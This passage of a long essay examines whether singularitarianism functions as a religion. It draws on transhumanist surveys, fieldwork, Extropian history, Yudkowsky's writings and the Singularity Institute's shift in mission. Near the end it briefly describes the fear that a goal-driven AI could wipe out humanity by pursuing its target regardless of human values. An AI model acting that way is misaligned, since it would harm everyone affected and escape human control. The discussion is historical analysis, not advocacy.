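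Robert Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, in 2007 while preparing his book *Apocalyptic AI*. The anthropologist Abou Farman studied Americans who hope that technology will let them live indefinitely for *On Not Dying* (2020). Many of them were involved in cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival. Anya Bernstein's *The Future of Immortality* (2019) describes similar circles in Russia, and Jon Bialecki's *Machines for Making Gods* (2022) is about the Mormon Transhumanist Association. Fieldworkers can see what people do as well as hear what they say, but they can get to know only a few people well, often the most committed.

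### God and the singularity

The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005 and received more than 1,100 replies. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) reports that when asked "Which of these best describes your religious or spiritual views?", 62 per cent chose a secular label, most often "atheist" (30 per cent) or "agnostic" (16 per cent). Another 24 per cent chose a religious or spiritual label, and the rest chose neither or didn't know. The religious and spiritual respondents were spread across many labels. The largest group, 6 per cent of all respondents, called themselves "spiritual", 4 per cent were Protestants, and Buddhists, Catholics and pagans made up 2 per cent each.

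The association also asked whether members expected human progress to come from "human accomplishment rather than divine intervention, grace, or redemption", and 93 per cent said yes. If the same people answered both questions, at least 17 per cent of them (24 + 93 − 100) were religious or spiritual and still expected progress to come from human accomplishment. The question is badly worded for some believers, such as a Mormon transhumanist who thinks that God works through engineers and would therefore reject the words "rather than".

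Other surveys found a similar secular majority. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, surveyed LessWrong readers yearly in the early 2010s. Each survey had more than a thousand respondents, and roughly four in five called themselves atheists. He also asked how likely it was that God exists, defining God as a supernatural being who created the universe. A superintelligence would not fit this definition, so someone could put the chance of God at zero and still expect a godlike machine.

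Some religious people support these technologies. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, who had studied new religious movements, asked 430 people, including about a hundred transhumanists, whether they approved of various proposals. According to Hughes, a third of the atheists and agnostics supported scanning and uploading minds, compared with 10 to 20 per cent of firm believers in God. Bainbridge meant this as a pilot study, and because nearly a quarter of the sample were transhumanists, it is weak evidence about the general public.

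Mormon transhumanists are the main exception to the secular pattern. Their association had only 120 members at the end of 2010, and 77 per cent of them identified as theists (Mormon Transhumanist Association, 2011). Every member has to support the association's creed, which includes a statement about God, so some presumably signed it without calling themselves theists. Signing a creed is therefore only a rough guide to belief.

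Belief in a singularity is harder to measure because the surveys described it only loosely. Reynolds (2008), in the critical blog post *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, quotes the World Transhumanist Association's 2007 survey, in which almost a third of the members predicted that emerging technologies would cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". That wording mentions neither superhuman intelligence nor salvation, and Reynolds takes "cataclysmic" to mean bad.

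Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, reports a later survey by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank that he co-founded. It used almost the same statement, with 2050 as the deadline. Among supporters of singularitarianism, 52 per cent agreed, compared with 31 per cent of the others. Hughes concluded that it wasn't clear what the supporters had in mind, since nearly half of them did not agree with the statement that came closest to describing a singularity. This counts against treating singularitarianism as a creed, because its supporters did not share even a rough forecast. Hughes adds that many transhumanists dismiss singularitarianism as a religious belief in a "TechnoRapture", and a third of the transhumanists who answered were hostile or indifferent to it. He isn't neutral, since he belongs to the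 movement's left wing and thinks that singularitarians neglect politics.

Geraci found even less belief among roboticists. Most of those he met at Carnegie Mellon had little interest in uploading or immortality, and Moravec's predictions played hardly any part in their daily work. One university is a small sample, and his visit predates the current AI boom, but Carnegie Mellon was where he was most likely to find Moravec's influence.

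### What the Swiss study asked

*The Transforming Relationship Between Humans and Technology* (Latzer, Festic and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,078 Swiss internet users aged 14 and over between June and August 2025. Of those who answered, 45 per cent agreed that there would be general-purpose AI applications "superior to humans in most or almost all areas of life", 28 per cent disagreed and 27 per cent didn't know. SRF reported that the 45 per cent believe in a future superintelligence, but an AI slightly better than most people at most things would make the statement true without being a superintelligence.

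Latzer and colleagues asked all respondents what such AI would mean for humanity, and 60 per cent expected a negative effect while only 17 per cent expected a positive one. So at most 17 per cent both expected this AI and welcomed it, and the true figure is probably lower. People who expect this AI but dread it are hardly hoping for salvation.

Latzer and colleagues nevertheless treat the expectation as an indicator of transhumanist belief. Their other indicators suggest that transhumanism is much rarer. They asked about "convergent technologies", which combine fields such as nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science. Only 21 per cent thought that these could develop people's physical and mental abilities, down from 27 per cent in 2023, and 8 per cent thought that they could solve almost all of society's problems, down from 13 per cent. *Evolving User Profiles and Adoption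 of Cyborg Technologies* (Frascaria, Festic and Latzer, 2026), a later analysis of repeated Swiss surveys, found that the group most convinced by wearable and implanted devices had grown while moving away from transhumanist beliefs.

The sample is much better than those in the transhumanists' own surveys because the researchers weighted it to match the Swiss online population. They report a margin of error of about three percentage points. But they recruited respondents from two online panels, whose members may be more comfortable with technology than other people.

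### Ritual

Surveys of transhumanists focus on opinions, so most of the evidence about ritual comes from people who visited the groups. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, describes a Sunday with the Extropians in a Los Angeles flat. They had a greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a handshake in which two people linked hands and reached up together. The ceiling was too low for one member, Jay Prime Positive, to finish the handshake as he liked to, with a leap towards the stars.

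Some Extropians also took new names. Max More, born Max O'Connor, saw a new name as a step towards changing oneself, much as some monks and nuns do. Another member, Romana Machado, had named herself after a *Doctor Who* character before she heard of the Extropians. The handshake sounds more like a fan club's habit than a religious rite, and McClellan, who spent only a short time with the group and enjoyed its oddities, may have noticed it more than an anthropologist would have.

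Cryonics has more elaborate practices. People who sign up typically wear a tag listing whom hospital staff should call, and a team may wait by the bed to start cooling the body as soon as a doctor declares death. Cryonics organisations then call the frozen person a patient. The steps before freezing all have a practical purpose, unlike throwing earth on a coffin. But calling the dead person a patient changes how the family understands its loss, as funerals also try to do.

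Latzer and colleagues looked for ritual in ordinary life, as part of what they call an "implicit digital everyday religion". They asked people about their favourite digital services, including WhatsApp and YouTube as well as chatbots. A quarter said that they began and ended their days with these services, but this is weak evidence of ritual because many ordinary habits fit the same description. Stronger evidence came from a question about whether the suggestions people received sometimes seemed to come from a higher, inexplicable power. 23 per cent agreed, down from 30 per cent in 2023. This resembles the tweets about blessings from the algorithm that Singler studied, and it doesn't require any belief about the future of AI.

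### Community

The Extropians had a small but real community. McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people who followed the mailing list. The Extropy Institute barely had enough money to keep going, and members had gathered in a flat to discuss what to do about it. Three Extropians had set up a shared house in Sunnyvale, which they called the Exclave, to "increase each other's productivity". Jay Prime Positive said he belonged because he thought the Extropians would "throw the best parties in the future", including one at the far edge of the universe.

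Most people with similar interests have much weaker ties to each other. In the LessWrong surveys of the early 2010s, most respondents had never been to a meet-up. Some of these readers may have felt that they belonged to something, but that is different from having people who will help when you're ill.

The Mormon transhumanists have such people, but mostly through their church. Bialecki's subjects were both Mormons and ex-Mormons, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association gave them a place to discuss how technology might raise the dead or make new worlds. Mormons had speculated about such things since the nineteenth century. The community is undoubtedly religious, but it was religious before its members took up transhumanism, so it isn't evidence that transhumanism creates a religious community by itself.

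The Russians Bernstein studied include the owners of a small cryonics company, researchers on ageing and followers of the Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov. They argue a good deal about what immortality is for and who should have it. These arguments make it hard to speak of one community with one set of beliefs, though they aren't evidence against a religion, since church members argue too.

### Moral demands

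Extropians expected a lot of themselves, mostly for their own benefit. Machado published a list of five things people could do to fight entropy: care for the mind, care for the body, plan their finances, learn self-defence and sign a cryonics contract. All but the last are common self-improvement advice, and none involves helping strangers.

Members of the World Transhumanist Association sounded more generous. Hughes reports that 81 per cent said their ethical code promoted the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial minds and animals. However, it is easy to agree with this on a questionnaire, and the survey did not show whether anyone had made sacrifices for it. Among the Swiss, 14 per cent thought that society and individuals had a moral duty to use convergent technologies to improve themselves and human welfare.

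Belief in a singularity may even reduce the demands on believers. Hughes complains that some singularitarians see no point in redistributing wealth or cutting carbon emissions if superhuman intelligence is about to solve everything. He compares them with believers who expect the Kingdom of Heaven shortly, but admits they may be a minority.

Fedorov's followers have the most demanding ethics of any group in these studies, because he taught that the living owe it to the dead to resurrect them. Fedorov was an Orthodox believer, which is further evidence that the groups with the strongest religious features inherited them from an older religion. The best-known costly promise among LessWrong readers, giving a tenth of one's income to effective charities, comes from effective altruism and doesn't depend on a singularity.

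### Consolation

The hope of not dying consoles some people. Regina Pancake, who made props for science-fiction films, told McClellan that she signed up to be frozen after a car crash shook her, and that this led her to the Extropians. Machado hoped to become "the world's most beautiful 83-year-old woman". Most transhumanists would probably understand the appeal, since Hughes found that 80 per cent of those surveyed thought it would be good if people could live for hundreds of years or longer. In the same survey, 78 per cent said they would consider uploading, but the question specified that it was the only way they could continue as conscious persons, and plenty of people who never think about computers might also say yes to that.

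Farman traces these hopes to secular life's own difficulties with death rather than to leftover Christianity. In his view, secular people learn that there is no soul or afterlife and that their lives are finite in a universe without purpose, but also that the future is open and that medicine should keep them alive. Immortalists try to escape this conflict with technology. If he is right, a secular upbringing could lead someone to hope to be frozen, and that hope would resemble belief in resurrection because both respond to the problem of death.

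Bainbridge approached the problem as a sociologist of religion. He and Rodney Stark had argued that people want some rewards nobody can give them, above all eternal life, and that religions offer promises in their place. On this theory, transhumanists who promise to deliver the reward itself compete with the churches. That would help to explain why the believers in his pilot study were less enthusiastic about uploading than the unbelievers. But only a third of the unbelievers favored it, so most of them did not accept the rival promise.

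Many members of the movement did not expect a comforting future. In the 2007 survey, according to Reynolds, only 46 per cent believed that humans and posthumans would be able to live together in one society. A future in which they could not would be less consoling than the Christian heaven. A cryonics contract also offers only a chance of revival, so the person who signs has to live with the uncertainty.

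### Who answered, and what they call themselves

Most of these surveys reached only people who had already joined a group or visited its website and who chose to answer. In a July 2012 survey published by the IEET and paid for by Terasem, 81.4 per cent of the 818 respondents said they were not religious. About two-thirds of the World Transhumanist Association's members had chosen secular labels in 2007. The movement may have become more secular in those five years, or the two surveys may have reached different people, and these figures are not enough to tell which.

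Part of the secular majority among the 2007 respondents probably also reflects who joins. Reynolds notes that 90 per cent of them were men, and American men are on average less religious than American women. A fair comparison would be with other well-educated men of the same age. The fieldwork has the opposite bias, because studies of people with cryonics contracts, or of members of a Mormon association, select those for whom the hope matters most.

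The labels people choose also can't settle whether their beliefs work as a religion. An atheist who ticks "not religious" usually means that he doesn't believe in God or go to church. Someone using a functional definition, which looks at what a belief does for people, can accept this and still say that the singularity gives the atheist's life meaning. But a critic who treats every denial as a sign of hidden faith makes the claim impossible to refute. Latzer and colleagues face this difficulty when they describe everyday religion as something users need not recognise in themselves.

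In 2026 the American publication The Free Press ran an essay by a writer close to the AI industry, answering the critics. The author describes a running joke at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area that AI researchers are "building God", but adds, "No one I have met means it literally". According to the author, outsiders hear the joke as evidence of a "God-shaped hole", as if clever people had lost their faith and were making an idol to replace it. The author disagrees, writing that most AI workers have lapsed from religion or never had one, and think the world consists of atoms and physical laws. The author adds that some are exhausted or afraid of what they are making, but most have good, full days and aren't searching for anything.

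This is personal testimony rather than systematic data. The author knows these people and can probably tell whether they are joking, but someone who missed an old faith might not mention it at a party. The essay also accepts that people need meaning and that intense, world-shaping work is one of the oldest ways to find it. A functional critic could agree and say that the work now meets the need that religion once met. Testing whether AI research does this more than other absorbing jobs would require asking AI researchers and, say, surgeons the same questions about death, purpose and belonging.

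## How singularitarians have answered the charge

The writer in The Free Press answered the critics by describing the people who build AI. Singularitarians have been answering the same criticism since the 1990s, mostly in other ways. Some list the differences between the singularity and the rapture, while others say that a resemblance proves nothing about the future. Some admit the resemblance, with a joke or even with pride. Yudkowsky wrote rules that he hoped would keep the movement from turning into a religion. Because "rapture of the nerds" combines five claims, an answer can refute one without refuting the others.

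### Ten differences

In 2012 James Hughes quoted a passage from Wikipedia's page on singularitarianism, which he supposed a singularitarian had written. According to the passage, although the singularity and the rapture share millenarianism and transcendence, they differ in ten ways. In this account, the singularity is rational and natural, its outcome is uncertain, and people cause it and decide what form it takes. The passage also lists as differences that insiders get no privileges, unbelievers suffer no revenge, there are no religious trappings, nobody imagines superhuman minds as people, and the belief rests on evidence.

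The list concedes the claim about images at once. It is meant to rebut the claims that belief in the singularity is a religion and that the forecasts rest on faith, and how well it does so depends on which singularitarian one reads.

The item on naturalism is the best supported. Yudkowsky made naturalism part of the definition of a singularitarian in "The Singularitarian Principles" (2000). He even asks people who believe, for moral reasons, that the singularity is humanity's "inevitable destiny" to keep quiet about it, because a natural event happens only if causes bring it about. Kurzweil calls the singularity our destiny, but he relies on physics and machines as much as Yudkowsky does.

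Kurzweil fits the item on uncertainty much less well. *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he treats his law of accelerating returns as proof that the singularity is inevitable. Vinge was far more doubtful. In a September 1998 discussion on the Extropians' mailing list (selected posts in Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998), he ranked the possible futures by likelihood. He put a very abrupt singularity first and no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software. David Wood, a British futurist whose business card says "singularitarian", writes in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* that no date can safely count as the earliest or the latest for the singularity, and that the result could be dreadful or wonderful.

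The singularity's human causes distinguish it from the rapture less than they seem to, because some rapture believers also try to bring their event about sooner. In February 2000 Rick Strongitharm told the Extropians that he had spent most of his first twenty years in a community that hoped to hasten the rapture by taking the gospel to the last unreached tribe. In a LessWrong discussion of Geraci's article in Religion Dispatches, a member quoted a Facebook group that similarly expected "heightened awareness" to bring the singularity sooner and had made 2045 its "deadline". The group's administrators included Michael Anissimov, who worked for Yudkowsky's institute.

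But the list also includes the claim that people decide what kind of singularity they get, and that difference is real. A missionary may hope to bring Christ back sooner, but he doesn't fear that another missionary's carelessness will change what kind of Christ returns. Yudkowsky and Wood both fear that careless programmers could build a machine that kills everybody. Anissimov agreed, and in 2011 he published a blog post titled "Yes, the Singularity Is the Biggest Threat to Humanity".

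"The Singularitarian Principles" excludes anyone who wants a private singularity, labelling such people "posthumanists". Yudkowsky feared that if the movement admitted them, others would call it Nazi, and would be right. He was also confident that a private singularity would not happen, because the forces involved would be so large that differences between human beings would matter about as little as the price of shoes does to a billionaire. But the definition only controls who may use the name. In Moravec's scenario, late adopters get eaten, and Hughes thought most singularitarians expected to be among the lucky ones.

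Moravec's robots eat the latecomers but have no wish to punish them, so the claim that singularitarians don't imagine revenge on unbelievers mostly holds. Roko's Basilisk is an exception, but it began as one LessWrong user's post, which Yudkowsky deleted. It also wouldn't punish unbelievers who have never heard of it.

Kurzweil again fits the next two items badly. His future God, with more love and more beauty, sounds much like a very good person. Wood avoids this by comparing a dangerous AI to builders who destroy an ant colony without malice towards ants. Singularitarians have few rituals, but Cory Doctorow found religious trappings in the story itself when he interviewed Kurzweil for the magazine *Asimov's*. In the article, which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, he says he can't tell whether the singularity is a spiritual or a technological belief system. He thinks it has "all the trappings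 of spirituality", since people who live right will survive until they can shed their flesh.

That leaves reason and evidence. Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* calls the singularity "an ideology based wholly on logic and rationality" and blames the comparison with religion on "intellectual poverty". The Extropians' discussion of 1998 gives a better idea of how singularitarians actually reasoned. Vinge had suggested that progress would race ahead once machines could run simulations faster than brains can. Robin Hanson made two objections:

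1. Progress sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years that ended a century ago, while human brains kept running at the same speed.
2. Computers became vastly faster over the following century, and progress hardly sped up.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that computers might still add too little to the world's total thinking power to show an effect. Hanson answered that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept improving at their usual rate, the economy might double every two years, or grow about 41 per cent a year. He wasn't sure this was fast enough for what Vinge described.

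Hanson complained that many people on the list expected a huge, fast change, but few expected the same one or for the same reasons. He had tried to focus the discussion on Vinge's version, and gave up when he concluded that Vinge would not defend his opinions about timing and speed. Max More, the Extropians' founder, had also disputed Vinge's timing. It was rational for the group to ask its most famous thinker for his reasons in public, and to say so when he didn't give them. The exchange also shows that the evidence was thin in 1998. Much better evidence exists now, at least on the speed of AI progress.

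### Would a resemblance matter?

In September 2000 the Extropians were discussing what singularitarians should call themselves, and the Australian writer Damien Broderick suggested "Vernans", after Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky answered that everyone was missing the point. He called the singularity a "physical event in our physical future" and said nobody cared what he or Vinge thought "unless I or he happens to be right".

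The strongest reply is that whether a machine can improve its own design depends on computers and software, not on whether the idea reminds people of 1 Thessalonians. This reply holds even if every comparison with the rapture is accurate.

In "Is Humanism a Religion-Substitute?" (2008), Yudkowsky also defends the wish behind the belief. People dreamed of flying by magic potion long before the Wright brothers, and he considers the potions irrational but not the wish to fly. Flight suits his argument because people eventually achieved it. Wood recalls that the physicist Lord Kelvin told an American newspaper in 1902 that no aeroplane would ever be "practically successful", and seventeen years later two airmen flew across the Atlantic. But people also wanted elixirs of youth and perpetual-motion machines, and no one has ever made either.

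A resemblance to religion can still be a good reason to be careful, because the more people want something to be true, the weaker the evidence their belief provides. Suppose, using invented numbers, that members of a group believe a true forecast 80 per cent of the time. They also believe a false one 10 per cent of the time if it is dull, such as a forecast of copper prices, but 40 per cent of the time if it promises them endless life. An outsider who starts with even odds, and learns only that the group believes the forecast, should then put its chance of being true at 89 per cent for copper (80 ÷ 90) and 67 per cent for endless life (80 ÷ 120).

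Doubts about the believers' reliability apply only to what they say, not to benchmark results that others can check. The reply therefore refutes critics who conclude that the belief is false because it resembles religion, but not those who take the resemblance as a reason to examine the evidence more closely. It also doesn't address the claims that the belief functions as a religion, expresses contempt for the body or serves the interests of the rich, since all of those could be true even if the forecast is correct.

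Wood accepts that enthusiasts have given critics an excuse. He uses the term "Singularity Shadow" for the enthusiasts' bad habits, which include certainty about dates, complacency about risks and hostility to any regulation. The writer Chace, in *taking back control of the singularity*, blames the "Rapture for Nerds" jibe on the overconfidence of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*. The jibe is older than both books, since MacLeod's novel came out in 1998, a year before the earlier one, but Kurzweil's confidence may well explain why it stuck.

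Wood then applies the same kind of psychological argument to the critics. Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity* borrows from Ernest Becker's *The Denial of Death* (1973), which argues that people build religions and cultures partly to avoid thinking about their own death. Wood suspects that critics can't face the possible end or demotion of humanity, and that some want the human mind to be special because of a religious faith they hold or once held. He offers no evidence about any particular critic. If a believer's wish to live for ever doesn't make the forecast false, a critic's fear of extinction doesn't make the objections false. Wood comes close to saying this when he insists that arguments must stand up without help from fears and desires.

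Wood thinks that winning people over will take "a credible, engaging, positive vision", and he promises that technology can lift the mind to higher levels of "transcendence". His seven-point stance contained no such vision or promise. Without that hope, the forecast looks much less like a religion, but Wood doesn't expect it to persuade many people.

### "We probably really are right"

Kurzweil has never seemed embarrassed by the comparison. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, he called a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", after John F. Kennedy's speech in Berlin. The book also has a picture of him as a street prophet of the end times. In the same chapter he quotes the writer George Gilder, who had called Kurzweil's views a substitute for lost religious faith. Kurzweil grants that there are at least surface similarities, but says he wasn't looking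 for a new faith. He had started plotting trends in technology to time his inventions so that the parts they needed would be ready.

This is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that he started with the wish and then found curves to support it. But the wish could still have influenced him afterwards, and he has been open about wanting his father back.

Kurzweil also writes that being a singularitarian is "not a matter of faith but one of understanding". This assumes that the singularity is coming, because nobody can understand a future event that won't happen. Faith and understanding are also compatible, and in the eleventh century Anselm, who became archbishop of Canterbury, described his own work as faith seeking understanding. Kurzweil defines a singularitarian as someone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for his or her own life. That description closely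 fits definitions of religion based on what it does for people. Kurzweil did tell Bill Gates that the world needed a new religion.

Max More had made the concession more precisely in his 1990 essay on transhumanism. He borrows the word "eupraxsophy" from the humanist philosopher Paul Kurtz, who coined it for a non-religious philosophy of life. More's followers would get meaning and direction from their philosophy, as believers do from a church, but without a god or an afterlife. He accepts that transhumanism serves some of the functions of a religion and denies only that it needs a religion's beliefs. This answers the second claim more directly than the Wikipedia list does, because the list leaves out what the belief does for the people who hold it.

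The futurist John Smart welcomes the comparison with religion. He expects telecommunications to link all human beings and machines into one "Global Brain", and notes that this is close to Teilhard de Chardin's Omega Point. The agreement would be some evidence for Smart if Teilhard had reached the idea independently and for good reasons, but Teilhard's confidence about the ending came from his Christianity. Smart's version is also the least like the rapture, because nobody leaves and nothing sudden has to happen. Vinge expected a "very 'gentle' take off" from a similar scenario, and remembered a man in the audience at a 1982 conference who thought it had taken place centuries ago.

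In the discussion that Strongitharm joined, Joseph Sterlynne made the frankest concession. He wrote that the singularity has many of the qualities of a classic apocalyptic programme, and that its believers, like those of all the others, say that this time it really will happen. He added, "But we probably really are right," and then, "At the very least we have a chance of being right."

Sterlynne knew how this sounded. He had just described the Millerites, American Christians who were sure that Christ would return in 1843 and then in 1844, and any of them could have written his sentence. Strongitharm, who felt rather silly about his own years of waiting, added in a postscript that "they only have to be right once". That is true, but a method that has failed many times deserves little trust. People who answer as Sterlynne did accept the claim about images completely and rely entirely on having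 better evidence than the Millerites had.

### Keeping it from becoming a cult

In "The Singularitarian Principles", Yudkowsky warned that the movement would attract "a lot of loonies" once it went public, and he wanted definitions strict enough to disown them. He said that the principles "surely are not articles of faith". Four of them define the word "singularitarian", and the other five describe what most singularitarians think, so a member may reject any of those five.

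Under the singularitarian principle of Independence, nobody, including Yudkowsky, has authority over other singularitarians except what they choose to grant. The principle also holds that a true singularitarian would carry on alone if all the others died in "a tragic trucking accident". In September 2000 John Grigg jokingly proposed renaming singularitarians "Eliezerarians". "Wash out your mouth with soap, Grigg!" Yudkowsky replied. "This is not a cult."

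Yudkowsky admitted that he might be a fanatic, but promised not to be a stupid one. He would keep his sense of humour and let the objection "That's stupid" outrank any ideology, including his own. Such a promise is hard for the person who makes it to test, since people who have lost the ability to question a cause seldom notice. His later conduct is better evidence, because founders of religions rarely withdraw their own scriptures. On his website, Yudkowsky now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which covers the Principles.

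But the same text shows that the belief serves Yudkowsky much as a religion would. He writes that 150,000 people die every day and that, because he is working to stop this, he can look any abused child or cancer patient in the eye. He says he lives without the background guilt that most people in rich countries feel. He also thinks that anyone who pictures the most intelligent being imaginable will start to reshape himself in its image, and Christians have long said something similar about imitating Christ. His rules against authority and dogma answer the charge that the movement is a cult, but a critic who defines religion by its function could still cite these passages as evidence.

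In December 2007 Yudkowsky stopped denying that his own side could become cultish. *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* argues that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards cultish behaviour unless it resists, as a house warms up when the air conditioning goes off. Neither a good cause nor a good name prevents this. He gives the example of a "semicultish" group with the slogan "Rationality! Reason! Objective reality!", meaning the circle around Ayn Rand. On this argument, Singularity Weblog's boast about logic is no defence. He wanted people to ask how cultish a group is, and where, instead of whether it is a cult.

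This also supports the argument that a resemblance is irrelevant, since on Yudkowsky's account a group can become cultish whether its cause is right or wrong. His comparison to physics is only a metaphor. One reader objected that heat spreads because there are more disordered states than ordered ones, and asked whether there are more ways for a group to be cultish than sane, but Yudkowsky doesn't count them in his essay.

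Yudkowsky's later essay *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?* (2009) is less self-critical. He says he used to worry about the cult accusation until he saw people make it against Paul Graham, who ran a startup fund and the discussion site Hacker News. Critics had compared the long hours of Graham's founders to the sleep deprivation that cults use. Graham didn't ask his readers for donations and wasn't trying to save the world, so Yudkowsky concluded that some people can't bear to see strong admiration. He began to suspect that this also explained the accusations against him. That doesn't follow, because he was asking for donations and trying to save the world. Graham's case shows that people make the charge too easily, but not that it is always wrong. In the comments, one admirer said he was reading the same science-fiction novels as Yudkowsky to become as clever, and that it "kills" him to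 know this won't work.

Brennan's 2025 article for *Asterisk*, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, examines how well this self-discipline worked in practice. It covers several damaging groups that grew up around the LessWrong community, including the Zizians, whom the authorities have linked to a series of killings. Several people Brennan interviewed said that Yudkowsky's collected essays provide the raw material for a cult. Brennan credits him with showing little interest in running one, keeping people around him who disagree, and discouraging isolation. But many newcomers wanted a trustworthy authority, and some found one elsewhere. Yudkowsky's restraint alone could not provide the constant effort that his own essay had said every group needs.

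### Bodies, patrons and regulators

These answers barely address the charge of contempt for the body, and some strengthen it. *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* ends by urging readers "to resist being human". Yudkowsky meant resisting the pull of the group, but a commenter took him more literally and listed what annoyed him about being human, including dying, bleeding, sleeping for a third of his life and being unable to communicate faster than about 0.005 kilobytes a second. The list expresses the same shame at being inferior to machines that Krüger found in Moravec. "The Singularitarian Principles" likewise advises people to identify the "anthropomorphic" parts of their personalities and to remove or counteract them where they can. More's reply, that transhumanists want to choose their bodies, remains the most direct.

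Yudkowsky's rule against private singularities partly answers the criticism about money and power, since it rejects paradise for a few. He also tried to define patronage away. In his example, Alice gives Bob a million dollars for a plan, and Bob hires Carol to write the program. Yudkowsky says Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because all three are pursuing the same goal for themselves. He admitted that nobody knew how well this would work. Even if Bob owes Alice nothing, she can still stop paying him. Yudkowsky's own main backer, Peter Thiel, later turned against Yudkowsky.

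Another principle, Nonsuppression, comes close to what the critics of the elite describe. Under it, singularitarians should not campaign for bans on one another's technologies, and Yudkowsky warned that a law on nanotechnology would lead to regulation of AI. His reasons were unrelated to profit. He thought that a ban would leave the research to terrorists and rogue states, and that nobody would build anything if everyone attacked the technology they feared most. He has since reversed his position and wants governments to halt the most advanced AI research.

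Wood has gone further towards the critics. In a blog post, Wood (2025) says that the problem of controlling AI has a neglected counterpart, the "Oligarch Control Problem", which he expects to become urgent before the "Economic Singularity". That is Chace's term for the point at which machines do so much of the work that most people can no longer earn a living. Wood thinks the public has to act before then, because afterwards it will have no leverage. Critics who worry about a few private owners controlling a robot workforce make the same argument, but Wood still expects the singularity and hopes it will go well.

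## How AI safety organisations left the singularity label behind

David Wood still calls himself a singularitarian, but the Singularity Institute, which did the most to promote the term, changed its name in 2013. Its founder had changed his mind about the singularity roughly a decade earlier, and the institute's stated reasons for the new name were unrelated to religion.

### An institute to bring the singularity about

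Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the institute on the first day of 2000. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set a target date of 2010 for a self-improving AI, and thought 2005 would be better. His message announcing the plan to several mailing lists, also headed *The Plan to Singularity*, gave the date and added, "Welcome to the millennium." He argued for the hurry like this:

1. A smarter-than-human mind with enough power could prevent any later catastrophe.
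2. AI is the likeliest way to create such a mind.
3. Nanotechnology is the likeliest way to wipe out the human race.
4. So somebody must build the AI before nanotechnological war becomes possible.

Only an event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system would count as a complete failure. Yudkowsky thought most singularitarians wanted to share the singularity with as many people as possible, so billions of deaths would probably be "at least a partial failure".

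Yudkowsky later admitted that the race against nanotechnology wasn't his original reason for pursuing AI. In his autobiographical essay *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls that he was already planning to develop AI at full speed when he noticed the danger from nanotechnology, which then became his justification for the same plan.

The plan also covered publicity. Yudkowsky wanted to present the full idea to programmers and internet tycoons, and a milder version to science-fiction fans and readers of *Wired*. He worried about how politicians, Greenpeace, televangelists and truck drivers who had lost their jobs would react. He considered toning the idea down for beginners, but saw no point in doing so on the advanced web pages, because he expected opponents to accuse singularitarians of plotting the end of humanity whatever they wrote.

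According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It became a tax-exempt charity the next year. The announcement, which appears in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gives the institute's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" and says it was beginning to "evangelize" safe AI design to other projects. Software companies already used "evangelist" as a job title, so the word is less religious than it looks.

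### From a goal to a danger

The institute's official purpose was to create a "Friendly" AI, so its founders had some idea from the start that an AI might not be friendly. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked whether a superhuman mind would be helpful or hostile. But he didn't yet feel the danger. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he compares his earlier self to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen but doesn't wear a seat belt. He had believed that the singularity could not go wrong if humanity survived long enough to reach it.

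Yudkowsky dates his change of mind to 2002, and says in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that it came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The plot involved a physical effect that forced a particular outcome. The effect had no mind, but it pushed the future into a narrow range of possibilities, as human planning and natural selection do. Yudkowsky called anything that does this an optimisation process. Such a process steers towards whatever target it has, and steering well does not make the target good.

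This undermined Yudkowsky's earlier argument that superhuman minds would question their goals and become ethical, because an optimisation process has no reason to question its target. He now concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity, roughly by turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

He wrote this account about six years afterwards and says he isn't sure of the order of events. One reader who had followed his work remembered most of the change happening a year earlier. Either way, the change came at least ten years before the institute renamed itself.

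The institute later described its history as more consistent than it was. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) claims that it had argued since its founding in 2000 that self-improving AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky had written about that possibility by then, but his plan of January 2000 named nanotechnology as the main threat and AI as the solution.

The mission statements that Timelines Wiki collects show a more gradual change. From 2000 to 2006 the aim was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. In 2007 it became developing "safe, stable" AI, and by 2010 it included improving humanity's chance of surviving its own technology. The 2013 version lists research, public awareness and advice first, and building a superhuman AI last, "as necessary".

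None of these statements contains the word "singularity". The Singularity Institute's newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), did define the word for supporters, as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. That definition includes no date, accelerating curve or promise, so the institute could have replaced "singularity" with "smarter-than-human intelligence" without losing any meaning. Outsiders who looked closely were already describing the institute's work without the word. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post from a charity evaluator, describes the institute's mission as lowering the risks of creating AI.

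### Selling the Summit and the name

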